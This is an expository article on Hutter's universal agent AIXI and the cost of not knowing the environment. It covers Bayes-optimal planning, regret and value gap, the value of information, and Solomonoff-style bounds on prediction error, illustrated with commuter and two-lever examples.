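# Hutter's optimal universal agents and the cost of not knowing the environment

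## What is a universal agent, and what is it compared with?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and should do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in a 2000 report and developed in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which shows how to plan when the planner knows how the world responds to each action, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which shows how to predict data from an unknown source. Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in the abstract of their 2024 textbook on this combination, reproduced in Hutter's publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*.

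*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. In a particular environment, an agent that knew the environment from the start could earn more than AIXI, and the difference is the reward AIXI loses by not knowing it.

### The interaction loop

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from rewards. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1.

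Suppose an agent is a commuter who has just moved to a new city. Each morning the commuter chooses an action, the bus or the train, and then receives a percept. The percept consists of an observation, which is whatever the commuter sees on the way, and a reward, which is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The *history* h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* π is a rule that chooses the next action from the history, such as "take the train unless it was late yesterday". An *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The true environment μ is the one the agent is in.

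These definitions allow an unusually wide range of environments. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) drops that assumption, so the next percept may depend on the whole history. It allows environments with hidden states, infinitely many states, and traps that no action can escape. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if complete histories serve as the states of the world, every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

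One remaining restriction is that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. This is accurate for a program playing chess, but less so for a robot whose computer is part of the environment.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The agent's goal is reward over the long run. Hutter gives the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end of a won game. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

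The *value* of a policy is the reward it can expect in a given environment. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, the rewards simply add up:

Vₘ(π, ν) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

Here E is the average over all histories that π and ν can produce together, each weighted by its probability. Without a fixed lifetime this sum generally grows without limit, as *AIXIjs* (2017), the description of a software demonstration of such agents, explains. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, for some γ between 0 and 1:

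V(π, ν | h) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … | h]

The expectation now starts from the agent's history h before step t. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also uses this factor. A value of 0.8 is equivalent to a reward of 0.8 at every step forever.

According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), geometric discounting is popular because its weights have a finite sum and because it makes plans time-consistent. The relative importance of two future days stays the same as they draw nearer, so the agent has no reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed. An agent that counts the next few steps in full and ignores everything after them is not time-consistent, and in some environments it behaves very badly.

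Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent needs to look. The *effective horizon* H(ε) is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting, this is the smallest k such that γᵏ ≤ ε.

| γ | Steps that carry 95% of the weight | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

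Ignoring rewards beyond the horizon H(ε) changes a value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting the horizon is the same at every age, but under other schemes it can grow. For example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step t must look about 99t steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight. Several results about learning depend on whether the horizon grows.

### Step one: average over environments

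The agent does not know μ, so it needs something else to plan with. Suppose the commuter knows that the bus is on time with probability 0.6. For the train there are two candidate environments: in one it is on time with probability 0.9, in the other with probability 0.3. The commuter gives each a prior weight w(ν) of 0.5. The *mixture* ξ is the weighted average of the candidates:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ), summed over all environments ν in the class

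The mixture is itself an environment. In it, the first train is on time with probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.6. Bayes' rule then updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability of what happened in that environment and rescaling the results. If the first train is on time, the weight of the good-train environment rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the predicted chance that the second train is on time rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the first train is late instead, that weight falls to 0.125 and the predicted chance to 0.375.

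AIXI does the same with every computable environment instead of two, so it needs a prior over an infinite class. Hutter builds this prior from a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal machine U, a computer able to run any program. For example, a string of a million zeros has a short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed-length program can translate between the two machines.

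The standard *universal prior* gives each environment the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight, and an environment ten bits more complex than another starts with 1/1024 of its weight. The programs come from a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents this prior as a compromise between two old principles: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data, and Ockham's preference for the simplest. More broadly, any prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment is universal in this sense.

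All of this assumes that μ is in the class. This assumption is fairly weak for the class of computable environments. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues for it on the grounds that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that there is no evidence that the universe is uncomputable.

### Step two: plan in the average

The agent now looks for a policy with the highest value in ξ, which it can find by working backwards. For each history that could precede the last step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it picks the action with the highest sum of expected immediate reward and expected reward from the best continuation. It repeats this back to the present, maximising over its own actions and averaging over the environment's responses. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

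The order of the operations matters. If the commuter has a lifetime of two days, any schedule fixed in advance has an expected total reward of 1.2, because in the mixture both the bus and the train are on time with probability 0.6 on either day. Under expectimax, the commuter takes the train on the first day, takes it again if it was on time, and otherwise switches to the bus. This raises the expected total to 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 1.29. The gain comes from what the commuter learns on the first train ride. Genewein and colleagues describe this as implicit exploration, in which the agent gets no bonus for curiosity and explores only where the information should raise later reward.

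Putting the two steps together gives AIXI. For a lifetime of m steps, Hutter writes the action at step t in one line:

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when the machine U runs them on the actions a₁…aₘ. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This sum is the mixture ξ in another form. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic programs.
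- The bracket rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating max and Σ are the expectimax plan, with a maximum over each action and a sum over each possible percept.
- The outermost arg max returns the action that begins the best plan.

The agent learns entirely through the last sum. The actions and percepts before step t are already fixed, so the sum excludes any program that fails to reproduce them. In the discounted version, the discount weights multiply the rewards and there is no lifetime m.

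An agent that maximises value in a mixture is *Bayes-optimal*, whatever the class and the prior. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the universal prior. The link between planning in ξ and doing well on average is an identity:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

It also holds for the lifetime sum, as the commuter example shows. The two-day plan earns an expected 1.77 if the train is good and 0.81 if it is bad, which average to 1.29. No policy can achieve a higher weighted average than the Bayes-optimal agent.

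Some programs in the universal class eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities in ξ can add up to less than 1. Results about agents that plan with probabilities adding up to exactly 1 therefore do not automatically apply to AIXI, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains.

AIXI is also incomputable. No program can calculate K exactly, and for a finite lifetime AIXI's actions are computable only in the limit. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Hutter therefore regards AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm. One computable relative, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without receiving the rules, but Genewein and colleagues still describe scalable practical algorithms as elusive. AIXI is useful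 as a standard for the most that any agent could achieve on the prior-weighted average.

### The informed agent, regret and the value gap

The *informed agent*, AIμ, is the standard for measuring how much value an agent loses by not knowing its environment. It plans exactly as AIXI does but uses the true environment μ in place of ξ, so no policy has a higher value in μ. AIμ still cannot foresee chance events, just as a commuter who knows that the train is on time with probability 0.9 will still be late one day in ten.

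Over the two days, the informed commuter expects 1.8 by taking the train if it is good, and 1.2 by taking the bus if the train is bad. The Bayes-optimal commuter expects 1.77 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, which is 0.03 and 0.39 less.

These shortfalls are examples of *regret*, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define as the expected reward an agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy. It counts every step from the first, without discounting:

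regret after m steps = Vₘ(AIμ, μ) − Vₘ(π, μ)

The *value gap* looks forward from the history h that the agent has actually reached:

value gap at h = V(AIμ, μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the train is always on time and the bus is always late, so the informed commuter earns 1 every day. Let γ be 0.9. One newcomer takes the bus for three days and then switches permanently to the train. Another spends the whole travel budget on a permanent bus pass on the first morning and can never afford the train.

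| Day | Switcher: reward | Switcher: regret so far | Switcher: value gap that morning | Pass holder: reward | Pass holder: regret so far | Pass holder: value gap that morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.271 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The switcher's regret reaches 3 and stays there, because later success does not make up for the first three days. Its value gap reaches zero on day 4, when nothing is left to improve. The pass holder's regret grows by 1 every day, but the value gap is zero from the second morning on, because even an agent that knew the whole city could do no better from the pass holder's position than ride the late bus.

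## Why does an optimal agent still lose by not knowing its environment?

A Bayes-optimal agent has to start with the same policy in every environment because it cannot yet tell them apart. A commuter who already knows whether the train is good takes it on both days if it is and takes the bus on both days if it isn't. No single policy matches this informed commuter in both cases, so even the policy with the highest average reward earns less in at least one of them.

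### The best value in the mixture

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), derives this loss from two properties of value.

The value of a fixed policy is *linear* in the environment, meaning that V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), as above. A policy's value is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's total reward times its probability. If the policy is fixed, only the probabilities differ between environments. The mixture ξ averages those probabilities with weights w(ν), so the policy's value in ξ is the average of its values in the environments ν, with the same weights.

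The highest achievable value is *convex*, which means that in the mixture it is at most the weighted average of the highest achievable values in the individual environments. Let AIξ be the Bayes-optimal agent, and let AIν be the agent that knows it is in ν. Then

V(AIξ, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(AIξ, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · V(AIν, ν)

The equality follows from applying linearity to the policy of AIξ. The inequality holds term by term because no policy has a higher value in ν than the policy of AIν. Hutter loosely summarizes the result as "a mixture can never increase performance". For the two-day commuter, the left side is 1.29 and the right side is 0.5 · 1.8 + 0.5 · 1.2 = 1.5.

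A choice between two levers shows where the word "convex" comes from. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown lever always gives 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one. The agent gets one pull and assigns probability p to the good world.

| p | Value of the safe lever | Value of the unknown lever | Best value in the mixture | Average informed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
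| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) graphs this kind of relationship. The value of each fixed policy is a straight line in p. The best value follows whichever line is highest, so it bends upwards. The average informed value is the straight line joining the ends of this curve, and the loss is the vertical distance between that line and the curve.

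The loss is largest at p = 0.6, where the two levers look equally good. For a finite class of environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this peak is also the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. Here, an agent can guarantee it by pulling the unknown lever with probability 0.4, which loses 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 on average in the good world and 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 in the bad one. So an agent cannot avoid a loss by rejecting priors.

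### Expected regret

The difference between the two sides of Hutter's inequality is the regret that the Bayes-optimal agent should expect under its own prior. For any policy π,

expected regret of π = Σ w(ν) · [V(AIν, ν) − V(π, ν)] = Σ w(ν) · V(AIν, ν) − V(π, ξ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so a policy minimizes expected regret exactly when it maximizes value in the mixture. The Bayes-optimal agent does this, so no agent loses less on average.

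Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any other policy's expected regret equals the unavoidable regret of the Bayes-optimal policy plus the amount by which its value in the mixture falls short of that policy's. A commuter who takes the train on both days regardless has an expected regret of 0.3, of which 0.21 comes from not knowing what the train is like and 0.09 from ignoring what the first ride reveals.

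In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) call the unavoidable part of the loss the minimum Bayesian regret. It does not depend on the algorithm, and they interpret it as the difficulty of not knowing the environment. The commuter's 0.21 is this kind of loss, so removing it would require knowledge of the train, while a better algorithm could remove the 0.09.

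The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the average loss, but another policy can do better in a particular environment. If the train is good, the commuter who always takes it loses nothing, while the Bayes-optimal commuter loses 0.03.

The same reasoning works for AIXI, even though its mixture includes programs that stop producing output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write the standard value as a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the history that leads to it. The probability lost when programs stop adds nothing to the sum, as if the interaction had ended and all later rewards were 0. The sum is still linear in the environment, so the inequality follows as before.

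### When ignorance costs nothing

Expected regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. This requires one policy that is optimal in every environment with positive weight. If such a policy exists, the Bayes-optimal agent also has zero expected regret, because it minimizes expected regret.

This can happen even when the agent is very unsure about its environment. Suppose the unknown lever pays either 0.7 or 1, while the safe one still pays 0.6. The agent cannot predict which reward it will get, but it should pull the unknown lever in either case. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) makes the general point for one-off decisions that knowing a quantity is worthless if the best decision does not depend on it.

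Aldridge also measures how much uncertainty a decision can tolerate before ignorance causes an expected loss. Suppose the unknown lever pays either 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d, with even odds. Up to d = 0.1, it never pays more than 0.6, so the safe lever is best either way and the expected loss is zero. Above that, the expected loss is (d − 0.1)/2, which reaches 0.2 when the payoffs are 1 and 0. In that case, the decision would stay the same if the uncertainty were only a fifth as large, a fraction Aldridge calls the decision-stability margin.

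The loss disappears when the graph's curve of best values coincides with the straight line of informed values. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) proves the corresponding condition for one-off decisions with linear costs.

Over several steps, an agent can also lose nothing by responding to what it sees, since a single policy can then be optimal in environments that call for different actions. Suppose the first pull gives no reward on either lever, but a light then shows which lever is better. The policy "watch the light, then pull the lever it indicates" is optimal in both environments. The agent starts out ignorant, but it learns which lever is better before its choice matters and without giving up any reward.

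AIXI cannot meet the zero-loss condition if it has at least two actions. One computable environment gives reward 1 if the first action is "left" and 0 otherwise, while another does the reverse. Both have positive weight under the universal prior, and no policy is optimal in both.

### What the agent would pay to know

Suppose someone who knows the true environment offers to name it before the first step. If the agent declines, it expects V(AIξ, ξ). If it accepts, it can use the best policy for whichever environment is named, so before hearing the name it expects the average informed value, Σ w(ν) · V(AIν, ν). The most reward it should give up to learn the name is the difference between these two values, which is its expected regret.

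Decision analysts call this amount the expected value of perfect information, which Aldridge traces to 1961 work by Raiffa and Schlaifer. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives "Bayes risk" and "Bayesian regret" as other names for the same quantity.

The agent has to decide how much reward to give up for the answer before hearing it. With one pull and even odds, it should give up at most 0.2. The answer turns out to be worth 0.4 if the world is good, because the agent switches levers, and nothing if the world is bad, because it would have pulled the safe lever anyway.

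A hint is worth less than the full answer. Suppose an informant names the right world 80% of the time. If the informant says "good", the agent pulls the unknown lever and expects 0.8. If the informant says "bad", it pulls the safe lever and gets 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the hint is worth 0.1, half as much as certainty. Gouverneur and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which is that processing what an agent knows cannot let it achieve more reward than it could with the original knowledge.

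The agent's prior, which may be badly wrong, also affects how much reward it would give up to learn which world it is in. An agent that assigns the good world a probability of 0.1 would give up at most 0.04 to find out, even if it is in the good world and about to lose 0.4.

### Two levers and m pulls

Suppose the agent has m pulls and the good and bad worlds are equally likely. The informed agent earns m in the good world and 0.6m in the bad one, for an average of 0.8m.

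With m = 1, the safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 and the unknown one has an expected reward of 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever. Its expected regret is 0.2.

With more pulls, the agent can use what it learns. After pulling the unknown lever once, it knows whether to keep pulling that lever or go back to the safe one. The safe lever reveals nothing about the unknown one, so the agent only has to decide whether and when to try the unknown lever.

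- If the agent first tries it on pull k, it loses 0.4 on each of the k − 1 earlier pulls in the good world and 0.6 once in the bad world. The expected regret is 0.2(k − 1) + 0.3, which is lowest at k = 1.
- If the agent never tries it, it loses 0.4 on every pull in the good world and nothing in the bad one. The expected regret is 0.2m.

Trying the lever at once is therefore best when 0.3 < 0.2m, which holds for every m of 2 or more. The first pull lowers the expected immediate reward from 0.6 to 0.5, but it raises the expected reward of each later pull from 0.6 to 0.8, so a single later pull is enough to justify the trial.

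| Pulls (m) | Average informed value | Value of always playing safe | Value of trying the unknown lever first | Lowest expected regret | Lowest expected regret per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 79.7 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The total expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and then stays there, so the expected loss per pull is 0.3/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. If the prior weight on the good world were smaller, the agent would need more remaining pulls to make a trial worthwhile.

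### Paying for information and going without it

The agent loses in opposite worlds depending on how many pulls it has.

| Optimal behaviour | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull: play safe | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two or more pulls: try the unknown lever once | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With one pull, the agent loses in the good world because it doesn't try the unknown lever, which is the better one there. It is still right not to try it, because it would have no later pull on which to use what it learned. With two or more pulls, the agent tries the unknown lever to learn what it is worth, and in the bad world it loses 0.6 finding out that the lever is worthless. From then on it acts exactly as the informed agent does.

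The loss from trying the lever occurs only once, but an agent that never tries it loses another 0.4 on every pull in the good world, or 400 over 1,000 pulls, and it never sees any evidence of this loss.

Being able to experiment also limits the value of being told which world the agent is in. An agent with 1,000 pulls ahead of it should give up no more than 0.3 in reward for this information, because it can find out for itself at that expected loss. If it had to commit to one lever for all 1,000 pulls, the same information would be worth 200. The lower value depends on the agent being able to return to the safe lever, since a bad first pull with irreversible consequences could also reduce its reward on every later pull.

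In a noisy environment, both kinds of loss can occur together. Hutter shows that the inequality also holds from any later history, with weights updated by Bayes' rule, so the commuter can recalculate the loss from not knowing the environment after the first train ride. If the train was on time, the good-train environment has weight 0.75. The best value for the second day is then 0.75 and the average informed value is 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.825, so the loss is 0.075. If the train was late, the same calculation gives 0.0375. These cases have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the commuter expects to lose 0.06 on the second day because one ride does not settle which train it is. The other 0.15 of the original 0.21 is the expected loss from the first ride, since the train is bad with probability 0.5 and taking it instead of the bus then loses 0.3.

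## How much does ignorance cost a predictor?

The commuter can only learn about the train by riding it, so finding out that it is bad means taking a bad trip. Someone who chooses each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses sees the same weather either way, so the choice doesn't affect how fast they learn about it. Such an agent is a *predictor*. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter describes prediction as guessing the future without influencing it.

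A predictor's loss from ignorance is bounded in every computable environment, not just on average over the prior. The bound depends on the complexity K(μ) of the true environment μ. No comparable bound holds for agents whose actions affect what they see.

### From prior weight to prediction error

Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions from the universal mixture converge to the true probabilities. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a version for any finite set of possible observations. Since actions make no difference here, μ(x₁…xₙ) is the true probability that the observations begin with x₁…xₙ, and ξ(x₁…xₙ) is the mixture's probability of the same event. The proof has four steps.

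1. The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν)·ν(x₁…xₙ), none of them negative, and one of them belongs to μ. Dropping all the others gives

   ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x₁…xₙ)

   This property is called *dominance*. It holds for sequences of every length.

2. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)) ≤ K(μ)·ln 2. The average of the left side over sequences drawn from μ is the *relative entropy* Dₙ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So Dₙ ≤ K(μ)·ln 2.

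3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the earlier ones. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per step, and Dₙ is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the individual predictions.

4. At each step, the relative entropy is at least as large as the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. Adding up the steps gives

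   Σₜ E[Σₓ (μ(x | past) − ξ(x | past))²] ≤ K(μ)·ln 2

For an environment of 100 bits, the right side of the inequality is about 69.3, no matter how long the sequence is. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if its terms tend to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The limit also restricts how often the predictor can be badly wrong. If the only possible observations are rain and sun, a forecast that is off by 0.1 for rain is also off by 0.1 for sun, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the sum. The expected number of days with an error larger than 0.1 is therefore at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,466.

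Dominance also bounds the predictor's *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) bits for an observation to which it gave probability p. The universal predictor's total log loss exceeds the informed predictor's by at most K(μ) bits. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the expected excess per observation must tend to zero, because this bound does not depend on the number of observations. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, extends the result from single sequences to datasets of many sequences, where the average excess tends to zero as the dataset grows.

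If the environment is deterministic, a simpler argument bounds the number of mistakes. Suppose the predictor always guesses the observation that is most probable in the mixture. Whenever it guesses wrong, the actual observation had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole history at least halves. By dominance, that probability can never fall below 2^(−K(μ)), so the predictor makes at most K(μ) mistakes. Hutter shows that this kind of bound is exact for some finite classes. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain that one cannot expect better in general, because with two possible observations the predictor can learn only one bit about the environment per step.

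### From prediction error to lost reward

A wrong probability costs nothing unless it changes the decision. Hutter illustrates this with the following losses, where the loss at each step can be read as 1 minus the reward:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

The umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. If the true probability is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.2, the predictor still takes the umbrella, so the error does not increase its expected loss. If the forecast is 0.1, it wears sunglasses, which raises its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.3.

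Hutter proves that the expected excess loss at any one step is at most √(2d), where d is the relative entropy of that step's prediction. Because of the square root, many small errors can add up to a large loss. If a relative entropy of D is spread evenly over n steps, each step can lose up to √(2D/n), for a total of up to √(2nD). The total excess loss can therefore grow forever even though the total squared error is finite, but it grows more slowly than the number of steps.

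Hutter's loss bound limits the excess in terms of L, the total expected loss of the informed predictor, instead of n:

excess loss ≤ 2·ln 2·K(μ) + 2·√(L · ln 2 · K(μ))

The bound holds for any known loss function with values between 0 and 1. Since loss is 1 minus reward, the excess loss is the predictor's regret. For an environment with K(μ) = 100 bits, it gives these limits:

| Informed predictor's loss L | Largest possible excess loss | Excess as a share of L |
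|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 100 | 305 | 305% |
| 1,000 | 665 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1,804 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,790 | 1.7% |

The top row covers deterministic environments in which the informed predictor has no loss. There the general bound of 139 is slightly weaker than the halving argument's limit of 100 mistakes. In noisy environments even the informed predictor keeps losing, and the permitted excess grows only as the square root of its loss L. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the permitted excess by less than 10, so the ratio of the two predictors' losses tends to 1 as L grows.

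Hutter's earlier *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proved that the universal predictor makes finitely many errors whenever the informed one does. His later work shows that non-Bayesian predictors cannot avoid the square-root term in general either. When loss counts wrong guesses, for every predictor there is some class and some environment in it where the excess essentially reaches the bound. He also uses the bound to show that if any betting scheme makes a steady average profit, the universal predictor eventually makes a profit too, after a time proportional to the relative entropy.

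### How the remaining cost falls as data arrive

The same proof works from any point in the history if the updated weights replace the prior ones. The total squared error still to come is then at most ln(1/w), where w is the current weight of the true environment.

Suppose the commuter stays at home and watches from a window whether the train is on time. The good and bad trains are the same as before, with equal prior weights. If the train is actually good, the limit starts at ln 2, or 0.69. A punctual first train raises the weight of the good-train environment to 0.75 and lowers the limit to 0.29. A late first train reduces the weight to 0.125 and raises the limit to 2.08. The average of these two limits, weighted by their true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.47. So the limit falls on average, but misleading data can raise it.

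Chernov and colleagues express the remaining cost in terms of complexity. Let K(μ | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it can read the data x seen so far. After l observations,

expected future squared error ≤ (K(μ | x) + K(l))·ln 2 + a constant

The main example is an environment that shows the same picture forever. A random 512 × 512 picture with 256³ possible colours per pixel has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's original bound allows millions of errors. But any sensible predictor should predict the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Once the picture is part of the data, K(μ | x) is close to zero, and the new bound allows only a constant number of further errors.

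The term K(l) grows at most roughly logarithmically with l, but Chernov and colleagues prove that it cannot be dropped in general. Suppose an environment outputs l zeros and then ones forever. Given the l zeros, a short program can reconstruct the environment by counting them, so K(μ | x) is close to zero. But a predictor cannot tell from the zeros that they are about to stop, so the first 1 comes as a surprise of about K(l) bits. A finer version of the bound uses a form of complexity in which the program cannot use the length of the data, and adds a term for how untypical the data are of μ. For typical data, this version does not grow with l.

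### Why the choice of machine matters

K(μ) depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the *invariance theorem* as

|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c

where c depends on the machines U and U′ but not on the environment ν. The constant comes from the length of the translator, the program that lets one machine run the other's programs. For a predictor, changing the machine therefore adds at most c·ln 2 to the limit on squared error, no matter how long the sequence is. AIXI's behaviour has no such protection.

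The constant can still be large. Suppose U′ accepts only inputs that begin with 1,000 ones, and runs the rest of the input on U. Every program is then 1,000 bits longer, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe on U takes 1,100 on U′. The loss bound rises from 139 to 1,525 when L = 0, and from 1,804 to 7,047 when L = 10,000. Requiring more ones can make the bound arbitrarily large.

The theorem is therefore most informative when the data are long compared with the translator. For short data, a reason to prefer one machine over another would help, but nobody has found a reason that is generally accepted. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem about universal induction, and probably the hardest.

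### Early steps and computable approximations

We can infer little about the loss on any particular step from a limit on the total loss. The loss on each step is at most 1, so a limit of 139 allows the maximum loss on every one of the first 139 steps. Chernov and colleagues contrast this with simpler classes, such as repeated independent draws from one distribution, where the error after n observations is typically of order 1/√n. The class of all computable environments is too varied for such a rule.

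Prediction errors can also return late in a sequence. Hutter (2009) notes that, even in a deterministic environment, the universal predictor at step t gives a wrong observation a probability of at least about 2^(−K(t)). This bound is relatively large when t has a short description, as one million does, because an environment that changes at step one million is fairly simple.

The theorem also doesn't supply a program that makes the predictions, which, like AIXI's actions, are computable only in the limit. A computer can approach the mixture's probability for a sequence from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimate can move up or down. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that a device that solved the halting problem would only recreate the problem, because the best predictor for everything computable with that device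 is not itself computable with it. Kusum avoids this regress with a different hypothetical device, which answers questions about programs that can consult it and sometimes answers at random. The best predictor for everything computable with this device is also computable with it, and satisfies the same kind of dominance bound. For ordinary computers, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient sequence prediction is possible if a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is feasible to estimate.

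Any real predictor can only approximate the mixture, and Li and Teng calculate how much error this adds. If an approximation has a relative entropy of at most η bits from the mixture, its additional squared error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is at most η·ln 2. In a single environment, however, its total error can be of order K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)). With K(μ) = 100 and η equal to a billionth of a bit, the second term is about 10²¹.

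This gap arises because the average gives almost no weight to rare environments. Li and Teng take an environment that outputs one fixed sequence, whose opening has a tiny probability q in the mixture. They replace the N predictions after that opening with coin flips. Because the opening almost never occurs in the mixture, the change adds at most qN bits to the average loss. But this environment always produces the opening, so each coin flip adds 1/2 to the squared error there. An approximation can therefore be nearly perfect on average and still do very badly in a particular complex environment.

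### When only part of the data is predictable

K(μ) measures the complexity of everything the predictor sees, including parts that do not matter for its decisions. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex, so the standard bound is huge.

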